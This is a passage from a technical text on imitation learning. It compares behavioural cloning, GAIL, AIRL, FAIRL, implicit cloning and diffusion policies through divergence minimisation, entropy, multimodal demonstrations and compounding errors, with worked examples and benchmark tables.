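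*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies a demonstrator who is still learning the task. If the only assumption is that the demonstrator's average shortfall eventually disappears, an observer can learn only which action the reward favours in each state. To learn more, the observer needs some sign of how the demonstrator ranks the worse actions. The demonstrator's choices provide this if better actions are assumed to be exponentially more likely, and the error in the inferred reward then has a bound that depends on how often the demonstrator visits each state. But the paper notes that a perfectly soft-optimal learner would need to know the value of every action, which is unrealistic for people.

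*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fits preferences and decision errors together, using choices made by language models playing personas with specified preferences. The joint model generally predicted new choices better than fitting only the preferences, fitting only how precisely the language models acted on the specified preferences, or assuming that they acted on those preferences optimally. Better prediction does not show that the inferred preferences are correct, because reversing both the preferences and the decision process would predict the same choices. The joint model avoids this ambiguity only to the extent that its built-in assumptions about decision-making exclude the reversed version.

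## What does each imitation method match?

If a learner will act in the same environment as the demonstrator, inferring a reward before training a policy can waste computation. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) proved that inverse reinforcement learning followed by entropy-regularised reinforcement learning gives a policy whose state-action distribution is close to the demonstrator's, so a learner can aim for that closeness directly without first inferring a reward. This result also lets us compare imitation methods by what each one matches and how it measures a mismatch.

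### Matching actions or matching states too

Behaviour cloning lowers the forward KL divergence between the demonstrator's actions and the learner's, but only in the recorded states. Its loss doesn't depend on which states the learner visits.

Suppose a walker always keeps to a path, and a policy cloned from recordings of the walker strays onto the verge once every 100 steps. On the verge, the policy can step back onto the path or carry on. The recordings contain no steps on the verge, so the cloning loss does not depend on what the policy does there.

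| What the clone does on the verge | Long-run time on the path | Cloning loss per step | Forward KL between state-action distributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always steps back | 99% | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Steps back half the time | 98% | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Never steps back | 0% | 0.01 | infinite |

Comparing state-action distributions therefore favours a learner that returns to the demonstrated path. The recordings don't show which action leads back, so the learner needs a model of the dynamics or some practice in the environment to find out.

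A perfect clone would match the states as well. Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, show that cloning also minimises the forward KL divergence between whole runs, because the demonstrator and the learner share the same dynamics, which cancel out. The divergence between state-action distributions can't be larger than the divergence between runs, but this limit is loose when some error remains. An excess loss of 0.01 per step allows a divergence of up to 10 over 1,000 steps.

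### From inverse reinforcement learning to distribution matching

Ho and Ermon start from maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, but let the reward be any function of state and action. To limit overfitting, they add a convex penalty ψ(r) on the reward. (They write the problem with costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed.) If ρ_π and ρ_D are the state-action distributions of the learner and the demonstrator, the inferred reward minimises

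ψ(r) + max over π of [H(π) + Σ ρ_π r] − Σ ρ_D r

Without the penalty and with a linear reward, this is the function g(θ) from the derivation of the maximum-entropy method.

The proof replaces policies with state-action distributions. Each distribution ρ belongs to one policy, which we recover by dividing ρ(s, a) by the sum of ρ over all actions in state s. A distribution is possible only if the weight on each state equals its starting probability plus the discounted weight that flows into it. These conditions are linear, so any average of two possible distributions is also possible.

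The expected return is linear in ρ, and Ho and Ermon show that the causal entropy is strictly concave in it. The whole expression is therefore convex in the reward and concave in ρ, and we can swap the order of the two optimisations. For a fixed ρ, the reward now has to maximise

Σ (ρ_D − ρ) r − ψ(r)

The highest value of this expression, ψ*(ρ_D − ρ), measures how well a penalised reward can separate the demonstrator from the learner. Mathematicians call ψ* the convex conjugate of ψ. The remaining problem is to find the policy that maximises

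H(π) − ψ*(ρ_D − ρ_π)

At the solution, the reward and the policy are each optimal given the other. The policy is therefore soft-optimal for the inferred reward, and strict concavity makes it the only such policy. So we get the same policy whether we infer the reward and then train on it, or match the distributions directly.

The choice of penalty determines how strict the match is. With no penalty, if ρ_π and ρ_D differ at all, rewards can make the gap in expected return between them arbitrarily large, so the learner has to match the demonstrator exactly. Ho and Ermon consider this impractical in large environments, where a finite set of recordings omits most state-action pairs and an exact match would prevent the learner from ever visiting them. A penalty can instead rule out every reward except linear ones whose weight vector's length is at most 1. ψ* is then the distance between the two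 sets of feature counts, as in Abbeel and Ng's method. This penalty is practical in large environments, but it can't distinguish policies with the same feature counts.

### GAIL

Ho and Ermon's own method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), uses a penalty between these extremes. It allows any positive reward and sets ψ(r) to the average of r − ln(1 − e^(−r)) over the demonstrations. When we put this into the definition of ψ*, the two averages of r over the demonstrations cancel. Writing D for 1 − e^(−r) then gives

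ψ* = max over D of [average of ln D over the demonstrations + average of ln(1 − D) over the learner's behaviour]

This is the objective for training a classifier to tell the demonstrator's state-action pairs from the policy's, where D is the estimated probability that a pair came from the demonstrator. The best possible classifier outputs ρ_D / (ρ_D + ρ_π). With that classifier, ψ* equals the Jensen-Shannon divergence minus a constant. The Jensen-Shannon divergence here is the sum of each distribution's KL divergence from the average of the two. It is zero when the distributions are equal and never exceeds 2 ln 2, about 1.39, even if they don't overlap.

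Training repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy in the environment and record what it does.
2. Update the classifier to separate these recordings from the demonstrations.
3. Use −ln(1 − D) as the reward and take a small step of reinforcement learning, with an optional entropy term.

Generative adversarial networks, which produce realistic images, use the same contest between a generator and a classifier.

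At the fork, suppose the learner starts by choosing each road half the time. The best classifier gives north a D of 0.59 and south 0.35, so the rewards are 0.90 and 0.43 and the learner shifts towards north. If it overshoots to 80/20, the rewards become 0.65 and 0.85, and it shifts back towards south. At 73/27, D is 0.5 for both roads and the rewards are equal. The steps have to be small because each pair of rewards only indicates how to adjust next. A learner that fully maximised the first pair would always go north. The equal rewards at the end explain why GAIL doesn't produce a reward that another learner could use, a limitation that Fu and colleagues point out.

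Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, using recordings of about 50 state-action pairs each. On the harder tasks, GAIL almost always reached at least 70 per cent of the demonstrator's performance. It matched the demonstrator on the simulated humanoid, where cloning never got above 60 per cent. But cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL on Reacher, in which an arm reaches for a target. GAIL also needed about as much interaction with the environment as the demonstrators needed to learn from the true reward.

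### AIRL and FAIRL

AIRL, the adversarial method for recovering a transferable reward, gives its classifier a particular form:

D = e^f / (e^f + π(a | s))

Here f is a learned function. The reward for the policy is ln D − ln(1 − D), which simplifies to f − ln π(a | s). Training the policy is therefore entropy-regularised reinforcement learning at temperature 1, with f as the reward.

Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019) showed in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* that, with the best classifier, a higher average reward means a lower reverse KL divergence between the two state-action distributions. The reward then equals ln(ρ_D/ρ_π), and its average over the learner's behaviour is minus that divergence.

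Fu and colleagues presented AIRL as a form of maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which minimises the forward KL. Arenz and Neumann (2020), in *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods*, found a gap in that argument, because the two methods' gradients are guaranteed to agree only once the learner already matches the demonstrator. They instead justified AIRL by proving that, with an accurate classifier, any policy update that improves its objective also reduces the reverse KL, however large the update is. During a policy update, AIRL holds f fixed but lets −ln π change with the policy. At the fork, f is the driver's log-policy reward, so AIRL can reach the 73/27 policy in one step, whereas GAIL has to take small steps.

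Ghasemipour and colleagues also introduced FAIRL, a version of AIRL meant to reduce the forward KL. It replaces AIRL's reward, h, with −h · e^h. The average of the new reward over the learner's behaviour is the negative of the forward KL.

| Method | Objective to minimise | Behaviour it averages over | Reward for the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | KL(π_D‖π) in recorded states | demonstrator's | none |
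| GAIL | Jensen-Shannon(ρ_π, ρ_D) − λH(π) | both | −ln(1 − D) |
| AIRL | KL(ρ_π‖ρ_D) | learner's | h = ln D − ln(1 − D) |
| FAIRL | KL(ρ_D‖ρ_π) | demonstrator's | −h · e^h |

The weight λ on GAIL's entropy term can be zero, and Ho and Ermon set it to zero on every task except Reacher.

### Why did the adversarial methods beat cloning?

Unlike AIRL, cloning doesn't match states, and it uses the forward KL instead of the reverse. Ghasemipour and colleagues designed FAIRL to separate the effects of these two differences. It matches states like AIRL but uses the forward KL like cloning.

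They trained demonstrators for four simulated robots with soft actor-critic and recorded 4, 16 or 32 runs of each. Following earlier work, they kept only one step in 20 from each run. They trained every method with three random seeds and tested each final policy on 50 runs. The table shows average scores when the policies took their most likely action.

| Method and number of demonstrations | HalfCheetah | Ant | Walker | Hopper |
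|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, 4 | −62 | 82 | 1,804 | 1,435 |
| AIRL, 4 | 8,043 | 6,024 | 3,979 | 3,393 |
| FAIRL, 4 | 7,924 | 6,607 | 4,297 | 3,379 |
| Cloning, 32 | 872 | 147 | 726 | 2,253 |
| AIRL, 32 | 8,347 | 5,984 | 4,433 | 3,425 |
| FAIRL, 32 | 8,302 | 6,365 | 4,807 | 3,428 |

Both adversarial methods beat cloning by a wide margin on every robot. FAIRL did so despite using the forward direction, so Ghasemipour and colleagues concluded that state matching was the main reason for the advantage. They took DAgger's results as further support, since it trains on the demonstrator's choice of action in states the learner reaches and did about as well as the adversarial methods. They drew no conclusion about whether the reverse direction helps, and noted that AIRL and FAIRL could each beat the other with enough tuning.

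### Was the comparison fair to cloning?

The cloning scores are a reason for caution. On Walker, cloning did worse with 32 demonstrations than with 4, although the scores with 4 varied widely between seeds. Ho and Ermon's clones also learned from thinned recordings, but performed satisfactorily on all four types of robot when given enough recordings. The demonstrators were different, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but the contrast suggests a better clone was possible.

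ValueDice tries to match the demonstrator's state-action distribution from recordings alone, and it had seemed to beat cloning. In *Rethinking ValueDice*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2022) found that clones often performed well early in training and then got worse, a sign of overfitting. When they added weight decay, a penalty on large network weights, the clones did as well as ValueDice and nearly matched the demonstrator with only one complete recorded run to learn from.

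The design of the network mattered too. Li and colleagues found that clones did very poorly when one network learned both the average action and its spread. Ghasemipour and colleagues' clones used this kind of network, with shared layers feeding separate outputs for the average and the spread. Li and colleagues' own clone predicted a single action and minimised the squared error.

Thinning the recordings also puts cloning at a disadvantage. Although 32 thinned HalfCheetah runs contain about 1,600 state-action pairs and a complete run has only 1,000, the complete run includes the action for every step. These simulators are almost deterministic and start each run from nearly the same position, so a clone that has learned the whole sequence can stay close to it. Thinned recordings omit 19 of every 20 steps, so the clone has to infer those actions. Li and colleagues tested their improved clone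 on complete runs, so we can't tell from their results how much of the gap it would close on thinned ones.

The adversarial methods could fill these gaps by practising. According to Li and colleagues, GAIL takes about three million steps of practice on tasks like these, while cloning takes none. They also proved that in a simple case, with one recording, finitely many states and a fixed number of steps, matching states gives no advantage without practice. If the learner acts at random in unrecorded states, the policy that best matches the state-action distribution is the clone. Ghasemipour and colleagues' experiment is therefore evidence that state matching and practice help together, but it doesn't show that state matching alone is responsible.

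Existing theory doesn't fully explain the package's success either. *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime* (2022) notes that earlier guarantees favouring adversarial methods on long tasks apply when there are many demonstrations, but the practical advantage appears when there are few. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) finds that the two approaches improve at similar rates as demonstrations are added. With either approach, halving the learner's shortfall takes about twice as many demonstrations in a deterministic task and about four times as many in a random one.

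Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) provide better evidence for matching states in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, for which they trained more than 500,000 learners on ten tasks. The learners did almost as well when the classifier was given only the demonstrator's states as when it was also given the actions. Cloning could not use recordings of states alone, because it needs actions to copy. However, the study also used thinned recordings, and its main comparisons were between versions of adversarial imitation, not with clones.

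Ghasemipour and colleagues matched states without a demonstrator. They wrote short programs that generated target positions, and trained a simulated arm to match them by tracing a wave around an imaginary cylinder. In another test, a robot learned to push a block around while keeping it inside a chosen region of a table.

### Does FAIRL really test the forward direction?

The case against KL direction as an explanation depends on FAIRL, whose reward has a flaw visible at the fork. If the learner chooses north and south equally often, FAIRL's rewards are −0.55 for north and 0.33 for south. Their average is −0.110, which is minus the forward KL, as intended. But reinforcement learning treats the rewards as fixed while it changes the policy, so these rewards would push the learner south, away from the driver's behaviour. Moving from 50/50 to 40% north and 60% south would double the forward KL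 to 0.22.

A reward of ρ_D/ρ_π would move the policy in the right direction, since it is 1.46 for the north road and 0.54 for the south road. The learner improves by comparing actions, so this difference is a usable signal even though the reward's average under the current policy is always 1. Ghasemipour and colleagues rejected the reward because they took that constant average to mean that it gives the learner no signal.

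They noticed that FAIRL's reward, oddly, severely punishes behaviour that is more common in the demonstrator than in the learner. They interpreted this as the learner starting at the edges of the demonstrator's behaviour and working inwards. Among state-action pairs that the learner visits more than about 2.7 times as often as the demonstrator, the reward does favour the more demonstrator-like ones. This may be enough to guide a learner that starts far from the demonstrator, and could explain FAIRL's high scores.

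Orsini and colleagues found that FAIRL did much worse than the other adversarial rewards in their first large search, and they left it out of their main experiment. They suspected that the exponential makes some rewards extremely large. FAIRL's success on four robots is therefore weak evidence about what happens when a learner actually minimises the forward KL.

### When the demonstrator has several strategies

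The direction of the divergence should matter little if the learner can match the demonstrator exactly, because the same policy then minimises every divergence. Arenz and Neumann note that an exact match is often impossible in practice, especially with single-peaked Gaussian policies. The choice of divergence can then greatly affect what the learner does.

Ke and colleagues study demonstrators who use several distinct strategies, such as passing a tree on the left on some runs and on the right on others. Each strategy is a peak, or mode, in the distribution of the demonstrator's behaviour. Forward KL is called "mode-covering" because it becomes infinite if the learner never does something the demonstrator does. Reverse KL becomes infinite if the learner does something the demonstrator never does, but the penalty for leaving out one of the demonstrator's strategies is limited, so it is called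 "mode-seeking".

Their simplest example has three actions, which we can think of as going left, going right and hitting the tree. The demonstrator goes left and right equally often and never hits the tree. The learner can't copy this. It must either choose one side every time or follow a fixed mixture that sometimes hits the tree. If the mixture hits it 20 per cent of the time, the divergences are:

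| Learner's policy (left/right/tree) | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Jensen-Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100/0/0 | infinite | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| 40/40/20 | 0.22 | infinite | 0.15 |

Reverse KL is lower for the policy that always goes left, while forward KL and the Jensen-Shannon divergence are both lower for the mixture, which sometimes hits the tree. If the mixture hit the tree more than half the time, the Jensen-Shannon divergence would be lower for the always-left policy, but forward KL would still be lower for the mixture.

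Ke and colleagues found the same pattern on a three-by-three grid with an undesirable centre square. They calculated the divergences for every policy in the learner's set. The best policy by reverse KL went round one side, while the best policies by the other two measures headed through the centre.

Their experiments on larger simulated robots are less informative. The version that used reverse KL scored higher than GAIL on three of the six robots and about the same on the other three. But the demonstrators were trained with reinforcement learning and used a single strategy, so the experiments didn't test the problem with the tree. Both methods also kept getting stuck, so Ke and colleagues mixed in 20 per cent of the true reward to make them work reliably. Ghasemipour and colleagues also used trained policies as demonstrators, and they agree that testing the effect of KL direction would require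 demonstrators with several strategies.

The argument for reverse KL is strongest when the policy can have only one peak. A diffusion or flow policy can represent both ways round the tree, so it does not have to drop one or drive between them. Dropping one is also a disadvantage when the variety is useful, for instance if something blocks the left side.

Human demonstrations are harder to match, because people vary in ways that even a flexible policy may be unable to reproduce. Orsini and colleagues had human recordings for two tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail with a simulated hand. AIRL's reward worked best on demonstrations from trained policies, but GAIL's worked best on the human ones. The people could stop when they thought they had finished, while the learner always had to act for 200 steps, so an exact match may have been impossible. Orsini and colleagues suspect that GAIL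 did better because the Jensen-Shannon divergence limits the penalty for visiting a state the demonstrator never visited, which is infinite under reverse KL.

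## Why does matching demonstrated behaviour depend on entropy?

A learner that only maximises reward need not reproduce the variety in a demonstrator's behaviour. Suppose a driver sometimes goes north at a fork and sometimes south. If the north road has the higher reward, the learner always goes north. It therefore assigns zero probability to the driver's southbound trips, so its log loss on them is infinite.

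Without an entropy term, no choice of rewards makes the learner prefer the driver's 73/27 split between north and south. The learner always takes the road with the higher reward, and if the rewards are equal, every split is equally good. For example, if the reward for each road is the log of the driver's probability of choosing it, north gets −0.315 and south gets −1.309. The learner then always goes north, because the driver chooses it more often.

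### The entropy inside reverse KL

The log-policy reward supplies one of the two terms in the reverse KL divergence. If p is the driver's policy and E_π is an average over the learner's choices, then

D(π‖p) = −E_π[ln p(a)] − H(π)

Minimising the reverse KL therefore means maximising the average of ln p plus the learner's entropy. A learner that maximised only the first term would send every trip north, and adding the entropy prevents this. The sum is highest at 73/27, where one more northbound trip in 100 raises the average of ln p by about 0.01 and lowers the entropy by about 0.01.

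Ghasemipour and colleagues expand the objective of AIRL, the adversarial method that minimises reverse KL, in the same way:

D(ρ_π‖ρ_D) = −E_π[ln ρ_D(s, a)] − H(ρ_π)

The last term is the entropy of the learner's state-action distribution, rescaled to add up to one. Since ρ_π(s, a) is the frequency of the state times the probability of the action there, the entropy splits into two parts:

H(ρ_π) = entropy of the states visited + average entropy of the action in each visited state

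Apart from a scaling factor, the second part is the causal entropy. The first part measures how widely the learner's visits are spread over states, and it is also needed to match the demonstrated behaviour. Suppose every trip has a second step, on whichever road the driver chose, where the only action is to drive on. If we leave out the state entropy and maximise the average of ln ρ_D plus the action entropy, the learner goes north on 88 per cent of trips. This is because the north road's popularity counts twice, once at the fork and once on the road, while the action entropy counts only at the fork. Restoring the state entropy brings the best policy back to 73/27.

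AIRL needs no separate entropy term, because with an accurate classifier its reward is ln ρ_D − ln ρ_π, and the average of −ln ρ_π is the entropy of ρ_π. Causal entropy alone is enough for maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, because its log-policy reward, ln π(a | s), depends on how likely the demonstrator was to choose an action in a state, not on how often the demonstrator visited that state.

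Behavioural cloning with log loss doesn't need an entropy bonus either, because the southbound trips are in the data and the log loss stops the learner from dropping them.

A learner needs this randomness to match behaviour, but not necessarily to score well. Ghasemipour and colleagues tested each trained robot policy twice, once sampling its actions and once always taking the most likely one. Taking the most likely action gave a higher average score for every method, robot and number of demonstrations. With four demonstrations, for example, AIRL scored 8,043 instead of 7,377 on HalfCheetah. The demonstrators were policies trained with an entropy term, so some of their variety was probably noise that lowered their reward.

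### Too much entropy

Because an exact matching objective already contains the right amount of entropy, adding more spoils the match. Suppose we give the learner at the fork an extra entropy bonus with weight λ. It now minimises

D(π‖p) − λH(π) = −E_π[ln p(a)] − (1 + λ)H(π)

This is entropy-regularised reinforcement learning with ln p as the reward and a temperature of 1 + λ, so the best policy is

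π(a) ∝ p(a)^(1/(1+λ))

The table shows the result for our driver, and for a second driver who goes south on only one trip in 100.

| λ | First driver's copy (north/south) | Average log loss | Second driver's copy goes south |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73/27 | 0.583 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 71/29 | 0.584 | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 66/34 | 0.595 | 4.5% |
| 1 | 62/38 | 0.609 | 9.1% |
| 10 | 52/48 | 0.673 | 40% |

The bias is proportionally largest for rare actions. If the second driver's southbound trips were mistakes, a learner with λ = 1 would make them nine times as often as the driver did. An action the demonstrator never takes gets zero probability, however large λ is.

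Ho and Ermon treat the entropy term in GAIL as a regulariser on the policy. The same λ distorts the copied behaviour more in GAIL, because the Jensen-Shannon divergence penalises a small mismatch about half as much as reverse KL does. With λ = 1, the first driver's copy would go north on only 58 per cent of trips.

Ghasemipour and colleagues say that λ is typically between 0 and 1. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) gives one reason for a positive value, which is that entropy makes the optimal policy unique. However, an exact match of state-action distributions already determines the policy in every state the demonstrator visits. Several policies can tie when the objective compares something coarser, such as a few feature counts, but a very small λ is then enough to break the tie. Making the feature counts a constraint, as Ziebart and colleagues do, avoids the trade-off between matching and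 entropy.

The other reason to add the bonus is to encourage exploration early in training. A designer who wants this can start with a larger λ and reduce it to zero. The bonus is also easy to add by accident. AIRL's reward already includes −ln π, so training its policy with soft actor-critic while leaving that algorithm's entropy term on produces the bias in the table.

### A wrong temperature

The bias formula also applies when someone infers a reward at one temperature and trains on it at another. The driver's choices determine only the reward gap divided by the temperature, so an analyst who assumes a temperature of 1 infers a gap of 0.995, and one who assumes 0.5 infers half as much. Both rewards fit the trips equally well, and training on either at its assumed temperature recovers the 73/27 split. Training at twice the assumed temperature gives 62/38, as with λ = 1 in the table, while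 training at half of it gives 88/12.

The scale of the inferred reward matters when we combine it with a reward from another source. Suppose the driver's true temperature is 1 and a new toll on the north road reduces its reward by 0.5. The driver will then go north on 62 per cent of trips. The analyst who assumed a temperature of 0.5 thinks the toll cancels the north road's whole advantage, and so predicts an even split.

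*Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for continuous actions. A diffusion policy is trained so that its denoising steps follow the slope of a single energy function, which is low for likely actions. If the demonstrator is soft-optimal, the negative energy multiplied by the temperature equals the soft Q plus a term that depends only on the state. Using the wrong temperature therefore rescales the estimated differences in soft Q between actions but doesn't change the actions' ranking.

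### Averaging into the tree

With continuous actions, it matters where a policy puts its probability as well as how much entropy it has. A common form of behavioural cloning puts probability on the wrong actions.

Robot learning often trains a network f(s) to predict an action by minimising the squared error. This is the same as minimising log loss for a policy that is a bell curve of fixed width σ centred on f(s), because the log loss of a Gaussian is

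(a − f(s))² / (2σ²) + ln σ + a constant

With σ fixed, only the squared error can change, and the prediction that minimises it is the average of the demonstrated actions.

Suppose half the drivers pass a tree one metre to the left of the trunk and half pass one metre to the right. If the network predicts a position x, measured in metres from the trunk, its average squared error is x² + 1. The error is smallest at x = 0, where it equals 1 and the car hits the tree. Always passing on the left avoids the tree but has an error of 2.

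Letting the network learn the width as well doesn't help. The best width is one metre, and a car that sampled its position from this curve would come within 50 centimetres of the centre of the trunk 38 per cent of the time. This curve has the highest entropy of any distribution with the drivers' average position and average squared position, so a maximum-entropy method with only those two features would also steer the car towards the tree unless it were given a feature for closeness to the tree.

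A policy that can have two peaks would learn both from the same data, so log loss is not the cause. One way to allow several peaks is to divide the range of actions into bins, as Pomerleau did with ALVINN's 45 steering outputs. But the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of action dimensions. A robot arm with seven joints and 45 bins for each would have about 370 billion.

### Implicit cloning and Diffusion Policy

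*Implicit Behavioral Cloning* (Florence, Lynch et al., 2021) proposed a network that takes in an observation and a candidate action, and outputs an energy E. An action's probability is proportional to exp(−E). This is the exponential policy with −E in place of the reward. The two ways round the tree both have low energy, and the actions between them have higher energy. To act, the robot searches for an action with low energy.

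As with soft actor-critic, the difficulty is the sum Z over all actions. Implicit cloning estimates it with counterexamples. For each demonstrated action, it generates a set of alternatives and trains the network to pick out the real one:

loss = −ln [exp(−E(demonstrated)) / (exp(−E(demonstrated)) + Σ exp(−E(alternative)))]

Florence and colleagues compared this with squared-error cloning on a real robot arm. They trained three models per method for each task and ran each model 20 times. Partly completed insertions and sorts earned partial credit.

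| Task | Implicit cloning | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Push a red block, then a green one | 85% | 35% |
| Push both blocks, in either order | 88% | 55% |
| Insert a block with 1 mm of tolerance | 83% | 7% |
| Sort eight blocks by colour | 48% | 20% |

These are large gains, but the table doesn't show that they come from representing several modes. The gap is smaller when the demonstrators could push the blocks in either order than when the order was fixed, although the either-order task also had four times as many demonstrations. The gap is widest on insertion, and Florence and colleagues attribute this to the need for abrupt changes in behaviour. A network that outputs an action directly is a continuous function, so it must pass through every value between two actions, whereas the action that minimises an energy function can jump from one to the other. In a simulated task with a sudden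 change of goal and only one correct action at a time, implicit cloning succeeded 95 per cent of the time in up to 16 dimensions, while cloning with squared error did so in only up to eight.

*Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) instead adds a random amount of noise to a demonstrated sequence of actions and trains a network to predict that noise. When the robot acts, it uses the network to remove noise step by step.

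The network still minimises a squared error, but it averages only over demonstrations that could have produced the noisy action it is given. Suppose that action is 0.6 metres to the left of the tree. If the noise has a standard deviation of 2 metres, the original action could easily have been on either side, and the best estimate is only 0.15 metres to the left. If the standard deviation is 0.5 metres, the original action was almost certainly on the left, and the best estimate is 0.98 metres to the left. As the noise shrinks, each run settles on one side, and which side depends on the random start and the fresh noise at each step.

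Predicting the noise amounts to learning the slope of the log probability. The normalising constant Z is the same for every action, so its slope is zero and the method never has to estimate it. Chi and colleagues say this is why their method trains steadily, while implicit cloning's success rate fluctuates during training. Predicting a whole sequence of actions also helps the robot stick to one side. A policy that picked a new side at every step could alternate between the two, much as ALVINN did at forks.

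Diffusion Policy outperformed the best earlier method by an average of 46.9 per cent across 15 tasks. In a kitchen simulation where people did the tasks in different orders, it handled at least four objects in 99 per cent of runs, against 44 per cent for the best alternative. When a real robot had to push a T-shaped block into place, Diffusion Policy succeeded 95 per cent of the time. A method that predicts a mixture of Gaussians succeeded 20 per cent of the time and implicit cloning never did, even though both can represent several modes.

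The type of network made a large difference too. In a simulation where the demonstrator pushed two blocks to two targets in a random order, Diffusion Policy finished the task in 94 per cent of runs with a transformer, the kind of network used in language models, but in only 11 per cent with a convolutional network.

### Do several modes explain the success?

The methods compared with Diffusion Policy used different networks, so part of its lead might come from its network. Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues tested this on 28 benchmarks in *Much Ado About Noising* (2025). They took networks designed for flow and diffusion policies, set the noise input to zero and trained them with squared error. On most tasks, these networks did about as well as a flow policy. The flow policy was clearly better only on a few tasks that demand high precision, such as hanging a tool on a frame.

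Pan and colleagues then looked for separate modes in the trained flow policies. If a policy had learned to pass a tree on either side, averaging many of its sampled actions would steer the robot into the trunk. But when they executed the average of 64 samples, the success rate fell only from 97 to 95 per cent on the T-shaped block, from 99 to 97 in the kitchen and from 80 to 76 on the tool task. At a position where the robot could go round the T-shaped block either way, all the sampled paths went to the same side. Chi and colleagues had reported that their policy chose left and right about equally often there, so the two papers' findings conflict even on the same task.

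Pan and colleagues think the modes are missing because the data are sparse. Observations have many dimensions and there are only a few hundred demonstrations, so the recordings rarely contain two different actions for nearly the same observation. A network can then fit different actions by switching between them as the observation changes slightly. In the kitchen, squared-error policies completed the tasks in as wide a range of orders as flow policies did. When the data did contain two actions for exactly the same observation, squared error still gave their average.

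Pan and colleagues also removed variety from the demonstrations by recording a new dataset for the tool task from a policy that always took the same action in the same state. Flow's lead over squared error shrank from 20 percentage points (78 against 58) to 8 (72 against 64). They stress that a gap remained, so variety can't be the whole explanation. But it may still be a large part, since more than half of the gap disappeared.

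Pan and colleagues' own explanation is that flow policies refine an action in stages and train each stage on noisy inputs. They built a policy with just two stages, in which the first predicts an action and the second corrects it, having learned to recover demonstrated actions from slightly noisy versions. This policy uses no randomness when it runs and doesn't try to learn a distribution, yet it performed about as well as flow. Adding noise without the second stage was no better than training with squared error, and a second stage without noise was worse. All the methods predicted held-out demonstrations about equally well. The staged ones did better in states away from the demonstrations, where their actions stayed closer to what the demonstrator did nearby, though Pan and colleagues say they don't know why.

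Zhou, You and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation, also involving the fixed-width bell curve, in *Residual Modeling Closes the Regression and Generative Policy Gap in Robot Learning*. They found that prediction errors on robot demonstrations vary in size from state to state, and that very large errors are more common than under a Gaussian distribution. Under squared error, an action's influence on training grows in proportion to its error, so a few badly predicted actions dominate.

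They replaced the Gaussian with a Student-t distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails, and had the network predict the distribution's width in each state. An error of ten widths pulls on the prediction ten times as hard as an error of one width under squared error, but only about half as hard under the Student-t with their recommended settings. The table compares success rates for some of their simulated tests. GR00T and π0.5 are large pretrained robot models.

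| Model and benchmark | Squared error | Flow or diffusion | Student-t |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net from scratch, RoboMimic | 81.7% | 93.8% | 95.3% |
| GR00T with a new action network, RoboCasa-GR1 | 5.8% | 14.0% | 33.5% |
| GR00T fine-tuned, RoboCasa-GR1 | 35.6% | 42.3% | 50.0% |
| GR00T fine-tuned, Fractal | 60.6% | 67.8% | 65.3% |
| π0.5 fine-tuned, LIBERO | 96.7% | 97.1% | 97.0% |

The Student-t policy has a single peak and chooses its action in one pass, so good results on these benchmarks don't require several modes or refinement in stages. Zhou and colleagues also repeated the averaging test on three large flow policies, with 16 samples each. They ran each comparison only once, and success didn't fall for any of the policies.

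Limiting the influence of large errors isn't enough. Minimising the absolute error also limits it, but when Pan and colleagues fine-tuned a robot model this way, it did worse than with squared error on three of four groups of tasks. On RoboCasa-GR1, Zhou and colleagues found that heavier tails and a variable width each helped, and that combining them worked best. The entropy of the policy in each state is the log of the width plus a constant. The network therefore learns how varied the demonstrator's actions are in each state, even though the robot uses only the centre of the distribution when it acts.

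Zhou and colleagues recommend their method for tasks with few separate modes, because with more of them it would still aim at the tree. They also haven't shown how smaller prediction errors lead to fewer failed runs. For a new dataset, the averaging test is an easy first check. If a flow or diffusion policy succeeds much less often when the robot executes the average of many samples, a policy with a single peak is probably unsafe for that task.

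## How do small errors grow over a long task?

One wrong action can take a clone into states the recordings don't cover, where it is more likely to go wrong again. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the total error from this compounding can grow with the square of the task's length.

### The quadratic bound

Suppose a task has T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. The clone makes a mistake, meaning that it chooses a different action from the demonstrator, in a fraction ε of the states the demonstrator visits. We can limit the extra cost in three steps:

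1. Until its first mistake, the clone visits the same states as the demonstrator. The chance that the first mistake comes at step t is therefore no higher than εₜ, the clone's error rate in the demonstrator's states at that step.
2. After the first mistake, the clone may do everything wrong. Each remaining step adds at most 1 to the cost, so a first mistake adds at most T.
3. The expected extra cost is therefore at most T times the sum of the error rates. Their average is ε, so their sum is Tε.

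extra cost ≤ T²ε

With an error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps, the limit on the extra loss is 100² × 0.001 = 10. If each mistake added a loss of 1 and had no further effect, the extra loss would be only 100 × 0.001 = 0.1. Doubling the length of the task would quadruple the limit of 10 but only double the 0.1.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) point out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that some tasks do reach the limit. The mistakes have to come early. Suppose that in a 100-step task the clone goes wrong on the first step in 10 per cent of runs and never recovers, and makes no mistakes in the others. Its average error rate in the demonstrator's states is 0.001, and its expected extra cost is 0.1 × 100 = 10. If the error rate is instead 0.001 at every step and the clone still never recovers, the expected extra cost is about 4.9.

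### DAgger

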